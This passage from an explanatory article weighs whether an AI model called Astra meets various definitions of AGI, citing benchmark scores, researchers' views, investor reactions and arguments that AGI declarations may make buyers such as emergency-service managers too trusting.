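| ARC Prize: acquires any human skill as efficiently as a human | Not shown | It would fail if it also learned the dialect more slowly than people do |

The AGI Society lists Astra's scores as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These are success rates on selected tasks, so they don't show whether Astra meets the charter's standard of outperforming people at most of the work that employers pay for. Gil Luria, a financial analyst, told Roytburg that Huang's idea remains "a hypothetical" until someone uses an AI model to build the kind of company Huang's test describes, or an agent builds one alone.

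Forrester says Astra has reached the first stage of AGI, which by its definition requires only effective work in a specific domain under close supervision. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the usual contrast between general and narrow AI. Astra passes despite two weaknesses that Forrester identifies. Its weakest area is collaboration, because current models clarify goals unreliably and don't adapt to a person's preferences over months. It also lost what it learned in the ARC games at the end of each run.

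Researchers who have thought about AGI for decades disagree just as much, and they could do so even if they agreed on every fact about Astra. Musser reports that Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Under OpenAI's charter, doing the same work faster might be enough to outperform a human. Agüera y Arcas counted much earlier language models as AGI, while Bach doesn't count even today's.

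Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra didn't fail at something trivial for an eight-year-old. He is probably right, but one such failure would disprove AGI only under a definition that requires every human ability. A definition that requires only "most economically valuable work" allows many failures.

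### Do declarations still matter?

There is a good case that declarations of AGI now matter very little. Now that the Microsoft clause is gone, OpenAI apparently gains no contractual rights by announcing AGI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. European regulators apply their own category regardless of what a company announces.

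Investors also seemed fairly indifferent. Roytburg reports that Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after Huang's post. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, rose 15%, but Luria attributes gains like this to Astra putting OpenAI back in the lead. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues that interest rates are a better signal than share prices. If investors expected AI to raise economic growth by several percentage points, inflation-adjusted rates should rise by about as much. But a paper he cites found that long-term US government bond yields have fallen slightly, on average, around major model releases.

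But this evidence concerns the days and weeks around an announcement. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, argued in 2025 that the promise of AGI has effects over a longer period. It said that companies make this promise central to their pitch to investors, and that the promise makes the technology seem inevitable, which lets governments avoid dealing with the harms of existing systems. The institute's example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed concern about AI's effect on the climate, arguing that people are not organized to solve climate change and AI has a better chance of doing so. Expecting AGI to solve everything later also makes it easy to postpone asking who can use AI now.

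The institute shows that people in power make such arguments, but it doesn't show how much funding or policy would change without them. Companies might raise similar sums by promising "superintelligence" or just by reporting their revenue.

The effect of AGI declarations on public trust may matter most for user groups. An investor can wait for sales figures, and a researcher can read the benchmark results. The manager of an emergency service usually can't test a model in dozens of languages, and Court and colleagues suspect that talk of superhuman AI makes such buyers too trusting. Researchers could test this by offering public officials the same translation tool, described to some as AGI and to others with a list of the languages its developer has tested. If the first group asked for less evidence before buying, declarations of AGI would be doing harm even though no contract depends on them.
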